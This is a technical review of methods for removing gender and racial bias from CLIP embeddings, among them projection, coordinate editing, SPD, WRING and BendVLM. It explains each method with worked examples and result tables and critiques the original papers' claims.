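Deleting everything the six prompts span removes more than gender. "A photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" share most of their meaning, and the subspace they span contains their sum, which carries that shared meaning, as well as their difference. The projection therefore also removes much of what CLIP uses to represent a photo of a person. It can also remove too little, because a few prompts may miss part of the difference between the embeddings of a male doctor and a female doctor.

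### Calibrating the projection with pairs

Chuang and colleagues dealt with the second problem by adding pairs of prompts that ought to mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They looked for a matrix P that stays close to the original projection P₀ but brings the two members of each pair together:

min over P of ‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

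Here S is the set of pairs, zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of one pair, and λ sets how much the pairs count. The loss is quadratic in P, so setting its derivative to zero gives the solution directly, with no training:

P* = P₀ [I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ]⁻¹

The inverted bracket acts on the text embedding first, shrinking it along the directions in which the pairs differ and leaving it unchanged in all other directions. If the squared differences along a principal direction of these differences add up to σ², the bracket multiplies that part of the embedding by 1/(1 + λσ²/|S|). P₀ then removes the part of the embedding that lies in the span of the attribute prompts, as before.

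The four-axis space from the first section (man, woman, older, doctor) shows what the extra step can add. The query "a photo of a doctor" was (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0.775), and projection alone turned it into (0, 0, 0.2, 0.775), which still has a component of 0.2 along "older". Suppose CLIP also associates male doctors with older age more than it does female doctors, so that the prompts for male and female doctors differ by (0.6, −0.6, 0.2, 0).

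- The squared length of this difference is 0.76. With one pair and λ = 1000, the bracket multiplies the query's component along it by 1/761, which practically deletes it.
- The query becomes (0.284, 0.316, 0.095, 0.775). It is now equally similar to the male and the female doctor.
- P₀ deletes the first two entries and leaves (0, 0, 0.095, 0.775).

The pair halved the association with "older", though no prompt mentioned age. Whether that is desirable depends on the search, since some of the association may be accurate.

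The second step of the example holds in general. Chuang and colleagues proved that the bracket by itself moves the query as little as possible while making it equally similar to both members of each pair. A larger λ brings the two similarities closer together. For classification they used λ = 1000, which nearly deletes the main pair differences, and they reported that performance changed little for λ between 200 and 1000.

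### What the prompts achieved

The main results come from 2023 and from the original CLIP models, so they are mostly of historical interest. These are the accuracies for ViT-L/14, the larger of the two versions that Chuang and colleagues tested for classification:

| Edit to the text embeddings | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
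| None | 72.8% | 87.6% | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Projection | 71.1% | 87.0% | 61.4% | 86.4% |
| Projection and calibration | 76.1% | 86.2% | 68.8% | 84.5% |

Projection alone gave slightly worse results for the worst group on CelebA. It seems to have helped a lot on Waterbirds, but the same three figures (worst group, average and gap) also appear as the projection result for a smaller model on CelebA, so one of the two entries is presumably a copying error. The calibrated results are not duplicated in this way, and they improved on the unedited model in both tests.

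A small network trained with labelled images on top of the same model still did better, reaching 84.6% accuracy for the worst group on CelebA and 86.9% on Waterbirds.

The wording of the pairs strongly affected the results. For CelebA, Chuang and colleagues needed only two pairs, one of a man and a woman with dark hair and one of a man and a woman with blond hair. When the pairs named only the attribute and not the class, worst-group accuracy on the smaller model fell from 82.2% to 52.8%, far below the unedited model's 75.9%. On Waterbirds it fell from 74.0% to 57.5%. The user therefore has to know the classes in advance. The result also suggests that CLIP represents the change from male to female differently for different kinds of people, since otherwise a generic pair would have worked.

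They then measured skew in image search on FairFace, using ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person" and "a photo of a criminal person". On ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model, the calibrated projection halved gender skew among the top 1,000 results, from 0.206 to 0.102. On ViT-L/14, gender skew barely changed, from 0.206 to 0.200, though racial skew fell from 0.768 to 0.461. The method finds its directions in text but uses them to rank photographs, and captions and photographs of men and women may not differ along the same direction in every model.

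For Stable Diffusion, Chuang and colleagues used the calibration without P₀. They asked GPT-4 for 100 job titles, built pairs from 80 of them, and tested the resulting matrix on the other 20. For those 20, the average share of pictures showing the more common gender fell from about 79% to 75% according to an automatic classifier, and from 83% to 76% according to human annotators. The edited model still produced no women for "carpenter", and the racial mix for "mathematician" barely improved.

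The matrix changed the embeddings much more than the pictures. The average distance between the embeddings of the male and female prompts for an unseen profession fell from 0.54 to 0.16. Applying the matrix to every prompt, as Chuang and colleagues proposed, must also bring "a photo of a female carpenter" closer to "a photo of a male carpenter", so users who ask for a woman would be less likely to get one.

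### Dropping or replacing single coordinates

A different approach treats the embedding as a list of some 500 separate numbers and asks which of them carry gender. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, introduced the first method of this kind for CLIP, called CLIP-clip. It needs images with gender labels, which they took from the words in human-written captions. It works in three steps:

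1. For each coordinate, estimate its mutual information with gender, a measure of how much knowing the one number tells about the label.
2. Rank the coordinates and choose the 100 with the highest scores.
3. Drop these coordinates from both image and text embeddings, and compute cosines from the rest.

On Flickr30K, this reduced the share of men among the gendered images in the top ten from about 68% to 65%. The share of queries with the right image in the top ten also fell, from 93.6% to 91.3%. The gender figures are averages over queries that keep the sign of the bias, so a search that returns too many women can cancel one that returns too many men.

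Wang and colleagues also tested photographs for 100 occupations from Google's image search. The average difference between photographs of men and women in similarity to the occupation's name fell by 42%, from 0.0111 to 0.0064. The difference grew for doctors and police officers but stayed below 0.01.

Dropping too many coordinates makes image search less accurate. On another dataset, MS-COCO, the top result was the right image for 46.1% of queries with 100 coordinates dropped and 11.3% with 400 dropped.

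Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, objected that CLIP-clip scores each coordinate on its own and that a shortened vector does not fit the decoders which turn embeddings into captions or pictures. Their method, SFID, keeps the length and overwrites the chosen entries:

1. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict gender from the embeddings of labelled faces. It also yields a score for how much each coordinate contributed.
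2. Select the 50 coordinates with the highest scores.
3. In a second set of faces, find those about which the forest is unsure, with a confidence of at most 0.7. Average each selected coordinate over these ambiguous faces.
4. In every new embedding, replace the selected coordinates with these averages.

For text encoders, Jung and colleagues trained the forest on biographies instead of faces. When a prompt to an image generator states a gender, they set the coordinates to their averages over examples that the forest confidently assigns to that gender. This avoids the side effect of Chuang and colleagues' matrix.

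The replacement values had a large effect in tests on XVLM, another image-text matching model. Filling the coordinates with zeros halved the retrieval skew, from 0.446 to 0.223, while filling them with the neutral averages lowered it to 0.041. Zeros preserved classification accuracy slightly better (54.7% against 53.7%). Random noise did poorly on both measures.

To show that SFID had removed gender, Jung and colleagues trained a classifier on the two most important coordinates before and after the edit. This is very weak evidence, because the edit sets each coordinate to the same value for every face, so no classifier could use them to identify gender. The test also leaves out the hundreds of coordinates that SFID does not change.

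CLIP's training loss also gives a reason to doubt that gender is stored in single coordinates, because it depends only on dot products between image and text embeddings. Rotating the whole space would leave every dot product unchanged but make each coordinate a mixture of the old ones. The loss therefore does not favour storing gender in a few coordinates, though details of the training procedure might still favour some of them.

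*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested both of these early methods on racial skew in FairFace searches and found little benefit. With ViT-B/32, CLIP-clip raised the skew from 0.568 to 0.713, and Chuang and colleagues' prompts raised it to 0.595. With ViT-B/16, CLIP-clip raised the skew from 0.528 to 0.544, while the prompts lowered it to 0.518. The starting values differ from those of Chuang and colleagues, so the set-up must have differed too, but a method that depends on exact phrases is likely to be sensitive to such changes.

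### Learning a subspace from labelled faces

Zhao and colleagues presented the third approach, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. They kept SFID's neutral average but replaced its coordinates with directions that can point anywhere in the space:

1. Run INLP on the labelled embeddings, with logistic classifiers.
2. Collect the deleted directions as the columns of a matrix V, and keep the first r of them. For their downstream tests, Zhao and colleagues chose r = 5.
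3. Train a random forest, as in SFID, and let m be the average embedding of the faces it is least sure about.
4. Replace each embedding x with x″ = (I − VVᵀ)x + VVᵀm.

The first term is the usual projection, and the second adds the same vector to every embedding. If the columns of V are coordinate axes, the formula replaces the chosen coordinates with neutral averages, which is what SFID does. SFID is therefore also a projection, but it can only remove directions parallel to the axes.

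The added vector is the same for everyone, so it cannot help a probe tell people apart. It can change which class CLIP picks, because it shifts each class's score by an amount fixed for that class before CLIP adjusts for length. Without the added vector, removing a direction along which all faces have a positive value would lower the score of every class whose text also has a positive value there. LEACE avoids this by subtracting only each vector's deviation from the overall mean.

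Adding the random forest helped little in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. It raised classification accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points on three models, with standard deviations of about half a point, and did not change the demographic parity gap. It was also slower than finding the directions, taking 310 seconds rather than 37 for the image encoder of ViT-B/32.

### What linear probes could still read

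Zhao and colleagues edited FairFace embeddings from ViT-B/32 and then trained new linear probes for gender, race and age. They set SFID to overwrite 100 of the 512 coordinates, twice as many as Jung and colleagues recommended.

| Edit | Gender probe | Race probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID for gender | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| 1 gender direction | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
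| 5 gender directions | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 gender directions | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 5 race directions | 94.7% | 27.5% | 59.9% |
| 10 race directions | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 5 age directions | 94.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 age directions | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

SFID failed to hide gender from linear classifiers. It overwrote a fifth of the embedding, but the probe's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A small drop is expected if the information is spread thinly. If all 512 coordinates carried equal and independent evidence about gender, with bell-shaped distributions, losing 100 of them would lower a probe's accuracy only from 94.7% to about 93%. The actual drop was even smaller, so the remaining coordinates must largely duplicate the gender information in the overwritten ones.

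SPD did much better with five directions, and removing them barely affected the other two attributes. But removing ten race directions cut gender accuracy from 94.7% to 68.3%. Removing ten age directions cut it to 55.5%, which hid gender better than removing ten gender directions did. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the directions found later carry more information about other attributes.

That does not explain why removing ten gender directions left race and age intact. A possible reason is that the embeddings had no age signal left after the first few age removals. The age probe's accuracy was 30.0% after five removals and 29.6% after ten. Guessing uniformly among nine age groups would give 11.1%, but always choosing the most common group would give that group's share of the data, and the plateau suggests that this share is close to 30%. Once the age signal is gone, a person's gender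 or race may be the best remaining clue to age, if the age groups differ in their gender or racial make-up, and further rounds would then remove gender and race information. The gender probe's accuracy was still above 50% after ten rounds, so the gender classifiers still had some real signal to use.

The meaning of "one direction" is also unclear for race and age. A classifier for seven races has seven sets of weights, so one round of INLP can produce up to seven directions, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they order or count them. According to the theory behind LEACE, removing six well-chosen directions is enough for seven races, and removing eight is enough for nine age groups. If those directions are the right ones, removing more can only cause damage.

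### How much the coordinate overlaps prove

Zhao and colleagues' second argument against editing coordinates was that the attributes are severely entangled. They trained a random forest for each attribute on the FairFace embeddings, took the 100 most important coordinates for each, and counted how many the lists shared. But two random lists of 100 out of 512 coordinates would share 19.5 on average (100²/512), a figure they quote for a different test but not for this one.

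| Lists compared | Shared coordinates | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 31 | 19.5 |
| Gender and race | 37 | 19.5 |
| Age and race | 20 | 19.5 |
| All three | 11 | 3.8 |

Chance would rarely give an overlap above 27, so gender seems to share coordinates with age and with race. The overlap between age and race is what we would expect from choosing coordinates at random.

Editing the embeddings for gender with SFID did almost no harm to race and age information in the paper's own probes. The race probe lost 0.2 points and the age probe 0.3. If SFID overwrites 100 coordinates to hide gender, it will overwrite 20 or more that matter for race, whether or not the model tends to store the two together. But race and age, like gender, are stored redundantly enough to survive the edit.

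Their other test compared the coordinates that best predict gender in FairFace with those that best predict it in FACET, a different set of photographs. The two datasets shared 24 of their top 50 coordinates, where chance would give 4.9, and 40 of their top 100, where chance would give 19.5. Zhao and colleagues read this as weak agreement and as evidence that the important coordinates shift between datasets. An unstable ranking could explain the result just as well. When many coordinates carry nearly the same information, a random forest can pick among them almost arbitrarily, and two forests trained on separate halves of FairFace might not agree much better. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the important coordinates shift between datasets.

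They did not run a corresponding test on their own method, and tested its transfer only through results on downstream tasks. They correctly said that directions and coordinate lists are not directly comparable, but they could have measured the angle between the gender directions learned from the two datasets.

### Why one direction was not enough

Removing one gender direction lowered the probe's accuracy from 94.7% to 92.9%. Zhao and colleagues inferred from findings like this, in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, that gender is not concentrated in a single direction. Yet Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* that deleting one direction is always enough to hide a binary attribute from linear classifiers on the data used for fitting. Both results are correct because they concern different directions.

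LEACE removes the direction between the average embeddings of men and women. SPD removes the direction defined by a classifier's weights. Those weights depend on how reliably each coordinate separates the groups, not only on how large the difference is, so a coordinate in which the groups differ slightly but almost without exception gets a high weight.

In a simple example, embeddings have two independent coordinates. In the first, the averages for men and women are 2 apart, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the averages are only 0.2 apart, but each group has a standard deviation of 0.05. The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its gap divided by its variance, which gives 2/1 = 2 and 0.2/0.0025 = 80. The classifier's direction, (2, 80), therefore points almost entirely along the second coordinate, while the difference between the averages, (2, 0.2),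 points almost entirely along the first.

If both groups follow bell curves, the classifier starts with an accuracy of 98.7%. The two edits then have very different effects:

- Deleting the classifier's direction practically wipes out the second coordinate. The averages are still 1.99 apart along the line that remains, and a new classifier scores 84%.
- Deleting the difference between the averages makes the two groups identical, and no classifier can do better than 50%.

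Someone who tried only the first edit would conclude that gender occupies two dimensions. In a 512-dimensional space with very unequal variances, the same thing can happen many times in a row.

This is why Ravfogel and colleagues made INLP repeat the step. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah and colleagues explained geometrically why one round is not enough with support vector machines, the type of classifier they used. Such a classifier draws its boundary where the gap between the groups is widest, so only the outermost points of each group determine its direction. Once that direction is removed, the groups can no longer be perfectly separated, but most of their points may still lie far apart.

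Ravfogel and colleagues also tested R-LACE on small greyscale photographs of faces, treating each photograph's 2,500 pixels as a vector. For every attribute they tried, such as smiles and glasses, deleting one direction brought the accuracy of linear classifiers to within a percentage point of always guessing the more common label. *TEMPER* (2026) studies embeddings closer to CLIP's, the 512 numbers that a face-recognition system stores for each person. LEACE removed at most three directions for four ethnic groups, and the group averages then agreed to thirteen decimal places on the training data, but nonlinear classifiers could still recover the attribute.

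So "subspace" is a fair description for race and age, which have several categories. SPD's results are good evidence against editing single coordinates, but not evidence that linear information about binary gender needs more than one direction. A subspace could still be useful for gender because the difference between men and women may have one direction among doctors and another among nurses, as Chuang and colleagues' trouble with generic pairs suggests. Removing only the overall difference would then leave part of the difference within each occupation.

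The single direction also depends on the data used to compute the averages. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) fitted LEACE to individual chest X-ray records but ran the probes on one averaged embedding per patient. On one model, a linear probe for sex still scored 0.683, where 0.5 is chance. The paper suggests the mismatch between records and patients as a possible cause. Patients with many X-rays count for more in an average over records than in an average over patients, so averages that match across records need not match across patients. The mismatch is likely to be larger when a direction is fitted on FairFace portraits and applied to photographs of people at work.

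Zhao and colleagues did not include LEACE or the simple difference between averages among their baselines, so it is unclear whether five learned directions make CLIP's outputs fairer than one well-chosen direction would. A fair comparison would also need a control that deletes random directions, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues matched INLP's better scores on association tests by deleting random directions after their own. Some of the effect of INLP's later rounds may therefore come from deleting any directions, even ones unrelated to gender.

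## Rotating or partly removing a direction instead of deleting it

Most of the methods so far delete the directions they find. Deletion shortens the embedding and can remove content that has little to do with gender. Since 2024, several groups have tried gentler edits, which rotate the embedding within the space spanned by the chosen directions or remove only part of its component there. Others adapt the directions to each query or leave some queries unedited.

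### Why projection strengthens other associations

Gerych and colleagues traced one side effect of projection to the length of the vector. Let v be the embedding of a query, Pv the part of it that lies in the attribute subspace, and d the embedding of some other concept, perpendicular to that subspace. Subtracting Pv leaves the dot product of v and d unchanged. But cosine similarity also divides by the length of the query, which is now shorter:

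cos(v − Pv, d) = (v · d) / (‖v − Pv‖ ‖d‖) = (‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖) · cos(v, d)

The factor in front is greater than 1 whenever the projection removes anything. In the running example, the query (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0.775) has length 1 and its projection (0, 0, 0.2, 0.775) has length 0.8, so the factor is 1.25. The similarity to "older" rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and the similarity to "doctor" from 0.775 to 0.97.

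The factor depends only on how much of the query lies in the subspace. If Pv makes up a share s of the query's length, Pythagoras' theorem gives a factor of 1/√(1 − s²). This is 1.005 for a share of 0.1, 1.25 for 0.6 and 2.3 for 0.9, so removing a weak association barely changes the other associations.

Many concepts are not perpendicular to gender. To cover them, Gerych and colleagues define the bias of a query as its similarity to one embedding, d₁, minus its similarity to another, d₂. If both have length 1, projection changes the bias to

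new bias = (‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖) · old bias + (Pv · d₂ − Pv · d₁) / ‖v − Pv‖

The last term accounts for the part of the association that came from the deleted directions. Let d₁ be "older" and d₂ "younger". If CLIP places "older" partly along "man", deleting gender also removes some of the query's lean towards "older", possibly enough to outweigh the factor. If CLIP places "younger" partly along "man" instead, the term has the opposite sign and the lean grows. Gerych told MIT News that with projection "you inadvertently squish everything around".

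### What the factor can and cannot change

Gerych and colleagues call the factor bias amplification, but for a single text query it cannot by itself make the search results more biased. It multiplies the query's similarity to every photograph by the same number, so the order of the results stays the same.

The subtraction can change the order of the results. Suppose the collection contains a young male doctor at (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) and an older female doctor at (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.742). The original query gives them scores of 0.98 and 0.635. Deleting gender lowers the man's score to 0.62, so the older woman now ranks first. The original query already had a weight of 0.2 on "older", but the much larger gender term outweighed it. Rescaling the edited query to length 1 changes the scores to 0.775 and 0.794 but keeps the new order, so the shorter vector is not the cause. The results may therefore lean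 more towards older people after the edit. Any edit that makes the query neutral on gender has this effect.

The factor does matter when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. For example, a program that tags every photograph above a certain similarity will tag more of them after the edit. The factor also matters when scores from different texts compete, as in zero-shot classification. Suppose an image's dot products with two projected class texts are 0.60 and 0.62, so the second class scores higher. If the projection shortened the first text's embedding more, the factors might be 1.25 and 1.05, which would make the cosine similarities 0.75 and 0.65 and put the first class ahead.

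### WRING keeps the length

The remedy that Gerych and colleagues propose is WRING, short for weighted rotational debiasing. It takes out the same part of the query as projection does, but puts back a neutral vector of equal length:

v' = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖ w

Here w is a unit vector that lies in the attribute subspace and is equally similar to every group. If the columns of A are the unit-length group embeddings, then w points along A(AᵀA)⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying this vector by Aᵀ gives **1**, so its dot product with every group embedding is the same.

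In the example, the groups are the "man" and "woman" axes, so w is (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0). The deleted part had length 0.6, so the edited query is (0.42, 0.42, 0.2, 0.775). It still has length 1, and its similarities to "older" and "doctor" have not changed. The two photographs of doctors from the first worked example both score 0.87.

WRING also keeps the information that the query is about a person. Suppose a photograph of a stethoscope on a desk is at (0, 0, 0, 1). With the projected query, rescaled to length 1, the stethoscope scores 0.97 and both doctors score 0.775, so the stethoscope ranks first. With the rotated query, the stethoscope scores 0.775 and the doctors rank first.

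WRING can move queries that start in different places to the same place, so despite its name it does not rotate the whole space. "A photo of a female doctor", at (0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.775), also becomes (0.42, 0.42, 0.2, 0.775). As with projection, the edited query no longer reflects the user's request for a woman.

### WRING in search results

Gerych and colleagues tested WRING on FairFace, on CelebA, on pictures of dogs that vary in breed and background, and on a catalogue of fashion products. For the photographs of people, the queries were words such as "bossy", "elegant" or "exotic". They measured bias as the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the whole collection. In each test they edited the queries for one attribute and then also checked another attribute that they had not treated. These are averages over the tests on each of three CLIP models,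 with group directions taken from labelled images:

| Model | Edit | Bias in the treated attribute | Change in bias for the untreated attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | None | 0.167 | – |
| ViT-L/14 | Projection | 0.048 | +26.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | WRING | 0.048 | +0.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | None | 0.135 | – |
| ViT-B/32 | Projection | 0.047 | +20.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | WRING | 0.045 | −1.5% |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION data) | None | 0.145 | – |
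| ViT-L/14 (LAION data) | Projection | 0.040 | +5.3% |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION data) | WRING | 0.044 | +1.6% |

Both edits cut the treated bias by about two-thirds or more, but WRING disturbed the other attribute much less. The projection results have standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points, so the increase on the third model could be noise. Neither edit helped much when the directions came from text prompts instead of images. The treated bias was then between 0.150 and 0.162, which on two of the three models was higher than with no edit. WRING therefore needs labelled photographs to be useful.

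In the detailed results for people and dogs, WRING changed the untreated bias less than projection did in 51 of 54 combinations of model, query type and treated attribute. The largest differences came from removing race on CelebA. For words about behaviour on ViT-L/14, projection changed the gender bias by 20.5 percentage points on average, and WRING by 0.5. The paper gives only the size of these changes, but projection must have increased the gender bias for at least some queries, because it started at 17.7 points and could not have fallen by 20.5. These figures are less reliable than those for FairFace because CLIP itself supplied the race labels for CelebA.

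WRING's good results in these searches must come from the vector that it puts back. Apart from the amplification factor, the two edits give a photograph x scores that differ only by that vector's contribution, ‖Pv‖(w · x). The amplification factor does not change the order of the photographs, so it cannot affect which ones reach the top.

One possible reason is that Gerych and colleagues defined each direction as the average embedding of one group's photographs. The male and female averages share most of their content, so projecting out both also removes whatever makes a query match a typical face. The vector w is equally similar to both averages, so it largely restores the shared part. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they could by projecting out only the difference between the two averages.

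### Accuracy on CelebA

They also classified hair colour on CelebA after editing for gender, and compared the results across gender and three attributes that they had not treated. FairerCLIP, another method in the comparison, trains on labelled data. Each cell gives the worst-group accuracy, followed by the accuracy gap in percentage points:

| Edit | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
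| None | 72.8%, 17.0 | 87.4%, 1.6 | 86.4%, 5.3 | 85.9%, 5.0 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8%, 11.7 | 82.7%, 13.5 | 83.3%, 12.8 | 84.2%, 13.5 |
| Projection | 78.9%, 11.9 | 85.1%, 5.1 | 85.3%, 6.4 | 84.6%, 7.3 |
| WRING | 80.6%, 9.2 | 85.6%, 4.1 | 85.0%, 8.9 | 85.2%, 5.2 |

WRING helped the worst gender group slightly more than projection did and left the smallest gender gap. For the other three attributes, every edit gave worse results than no edit. WRING did better than projection on age and nose shape but worse on skin tone, where it widened the gap from 5.3 points to 8.9, while projection widened it to 6.4. Gerych and colleagues describe the results for the untreated attributes as very close to the baseline. That is fair for worst-group accuracy, which fell by at most 1.8 points, but not for the gaps in age and skin tone. The table has no error margins, so some of these differences may be due to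 chance.

They also claim that WRING consistently maintains accuracy in searches of the fashion catalogue. It mostly did with directions from images, but on the LAION model, accuracy for tops fell from 81.3% to 63.2% after a WRING edit for colour and to 77.1% after projection. The standard deviations were about 10 points.

Preserving length may matter more inside a generative model, where a vector's length also affects later layers. *GGSS* compares rotation with ordinary subtraction in four such models, keeping the rest of its method the same. In the three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, the difference was within sampling noise. In Pixtral, which has 12 billion, rotation reduced bias significantly more, and subtraction lowered the score on a test of general visual ability by 6.3 points. Since Pixtral is the only model of that size in the comparison, we can't tell whether its scale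 or something else about it made the difference.

### Removing only the difference between groups

Lian and colleagues object to the choice of subspace instead, because the span of the group prompts also contains what they share, such as "doctor". Their method deals only with the differences between groups:

1. A language model adds each group to the user's prompt and writes several variants, such as "a photo of a masculine doctor". Lian and colleagues used GPT-5, but two other models worked about equally well.
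2. CLIP encodes the variants. The average for each group, rescaled to length 1, is that group's prototype.
3. Subtract one group's prototype from each of the others. These differences span the attribute subspace, which has one dimension for two groups and at most n − 1 for n groups.

The method needs no labelled images and no training. If the two prototypes lie at (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), their difference points along (1, −1, 0, 0). The example query then splits into two parts:

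- (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0), which lies in the attribute subspace. Lian and colleagues call its length, 0.424, the attribute leakage.
- (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.775), which is perpendicular to it and has length 0.906.

Deleting the difference completely and rescaling gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.22, 0.86). This query is equally similar to "man" and "woman", and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.906, compared with 0.8 after projecting out both axes. The weight of "older" rises only to 0.22 because this edit shortens the vector less than projecting out both axes does.

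### Stopping at a computed compromise

Lian and colleagues do not delete the whole difference. They look for an edited query u that has little leakage but also stays close to the original e. They measure the damage as 1 − u · e and call it the self-utility loss. Write p for the original leakage and q for the length of the perpendicular part. They proved that the best candidates have a leakage α between 0 and p, and that each costs

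V(α) = 1 − αp − √(1 − α²) q

The loss is zero when the query is unchanged (α = p) and 1 − q, or 0.094 in the example, when the whole difference is deleted (α = 0). The loss increases as leakage falls, so the user must choose a value of α between these two.

To choose one without any data, Lian and colleagues divide leakage and loss by their largest possible values, and then make the worse of the two as small as possible. As one falls the other rises, so the best point is where they are equal:

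α/p = V(α)/(1 − q)

Solving this equation gives

α* = (E − q√(E² − p²)) / (E² + q²), where E = p + (1 − q)/p

In the example, E is 0.647 and α* is 0.165. Leakage falls from 0.424 to 0.165, which is 39% of its original value, and the loss is 0.037, which is 39% of the loss from complete removal.

The method leaves some gender information by design. Lian and colleagues prove that no other edit has both less leakage and a smaller loss, but this is also true of every other point between 0 and p. The stopping point depends on how they scaled leakage and loss. Without that scaling, the same rule would stop at a leakage of 0.068.

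The edits can now be compared on the same query, with each result rescaled to length 1:

| Edit | Man | Woman | Older | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| WRING | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Difference deleted | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Lian and colleagues' compromise | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.84 |

With the compromise, the male doctor scores 0.94 and the female doctor 0.80, so the difference falls from 0.36 to 0.14. Because the man still ranks first, Lian and colleagues also edit the photographs, which reduces the difference to 0.05. The man will still rank first if the two photographs are otherwise identical, but in a real collection small differences in pose or setting can now decide the order. In their own test on Flickr30K, editing only the queries lowered gender skew from 0.203 to 0.133, and editing the images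 as well lowered it to 0.118.

### What the utility bound covers

Lian and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the edit can change the match between an image and a text. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the old and new embedding is exactly twice the self-utility loss. Write ℓ_I for the loss of the image and ℓ_T for the loss of the text. The triangle inequality then gives

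|new similarity − old similarity| ≤ √(2ℓ_I) + √(2ℓ_T)

This limit holds for every image-text pair, without any assumption about the data, but it is loose. In the example, both losses are 0.037, so no similarity can change by more than 0.54. The man's score changes by less than 0.01, and the woman's rises by 0.30, from 0.62 to 0.92.

Much smaller changes can reorder search results. In the occupation photographs that Wang and colleagues studied, similarity to the query differed between men and women by about 0.01 on average. For the bound to rule out a change of that size, each edited embedding would need a cosine similarity of about 0.99999 to the original.

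The bound also counts every change as damage. The woman's score rises by 0.30 because the edit works as intended, but this counts against utility just as a worse match would. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is geometric and does not cover classification scores or recall. Those have to be measured, and a later section reports their benchmarks.

### BendVLM: directions for each query

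Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, had already adapted the directions to each query. They reasoned that the direction from a male to a female nurse need not be the one from a baby boy to a baby girl. Their method works on one query at a time, and nobody has to know the possible queries in advance:

1. A small language model writes male and female versions of the query, such as "a picture of a male nurse".
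2. Subtract the original query's embedding from each version's. Project the query away from these differences and from the embeddings of general phrases such as "a picture of a man".
3. In a reference collection with gender labels, find the 100 men and the 100 women whose photographs best match the projected query. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be their average embeddings.
4. Move the query as little as possible until it is equally similar to μ₁ and μ₂.

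The last two steps are there because a query can be perpendicular to every text direction and still match photographs of men better. For two groups, the paper's formula for step 4 simplifies to

z* = z − [(μ₁ − μ₂) · z / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²] (μ₁ − μ₂)

rescaled to length 1. This is a projection again. It deletes one direction, the difference between the average man and the average woman among the photographs that match this query. For more than two groups, a numerical solver finds the answer.

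Gerych and colleagues tested it with negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". These are the skews on FairFace, alongside the fixed projection of Chuang and colleagues:

| Edit | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 0.300 | 0.808 | 0.772 |
| Fixed projection | 0.520 | 0.155 | 0.808 | 0.744 |
| BendVLM | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.553 | 0.462 |

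BendVLM clearly did best, especially for gender. But it had an advantage because the labelled reference photographs and the test photographs were two halves of the same dataset. A company with a different image collection would have to label its own photographs or accept a worse match.

The paper's most informative experiment removed gender and then measured racial skew. For four queries about hair colour on FairFace, the skew was 0.606 without an edit and 0.826 after the fixed projection. (The paper lists these numbers under "KL divergence" and smaller ones under "MaxSkew". The headings must be swapped, since this divergence cannot exceed the skew.) The full BendVLM method raised the skew to 0.837. Steps 1 and 2 alone raised it to 0.873, but steps 3 and 4 alone left it at 0.594, about the same as without an edit.

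Because these are search rankings, the shorter vector cannot have caused the increase. Steps 3 and 4 are also a projection, and they did no measurable harm. The damage seems to come not from projection itself but from deleting whole phrases such as "a picture of a man", which also removes everything they share with other descriptions of people. The experiment used only one dataset and four queries, but its result fits the likely reason for WRING's advantage. When the WRING team replaced projection with rotation in a pipeline with query-specific directions, rotation again disturbed the untreated attribute less.

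Results for image captions were weaker. Gerych and colleagues picked 20 photographs for which a CLIP-based captioning model had written harmful captions. After the edit, they judged six captions less harmful, three more harmful and eleven unchanged. In a test on 1,600 faces, average negative sentiment fell for every racial group, and the largest difference between groups shrank from 0.161 to 0.095. However, CLIP did the scoring, so its biases may have affected the result.

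### Deciding whether to edit at all

Projection, WRING and BendVLM would erase a gender that the user asked for if applied to every query. Lian and colleagues' compromise keeps part of that gender information by design. Gerych and colleagues suggest not editing queries that contain words such as "male". Most queries have nothing to do with people, and editing them can only do harm.

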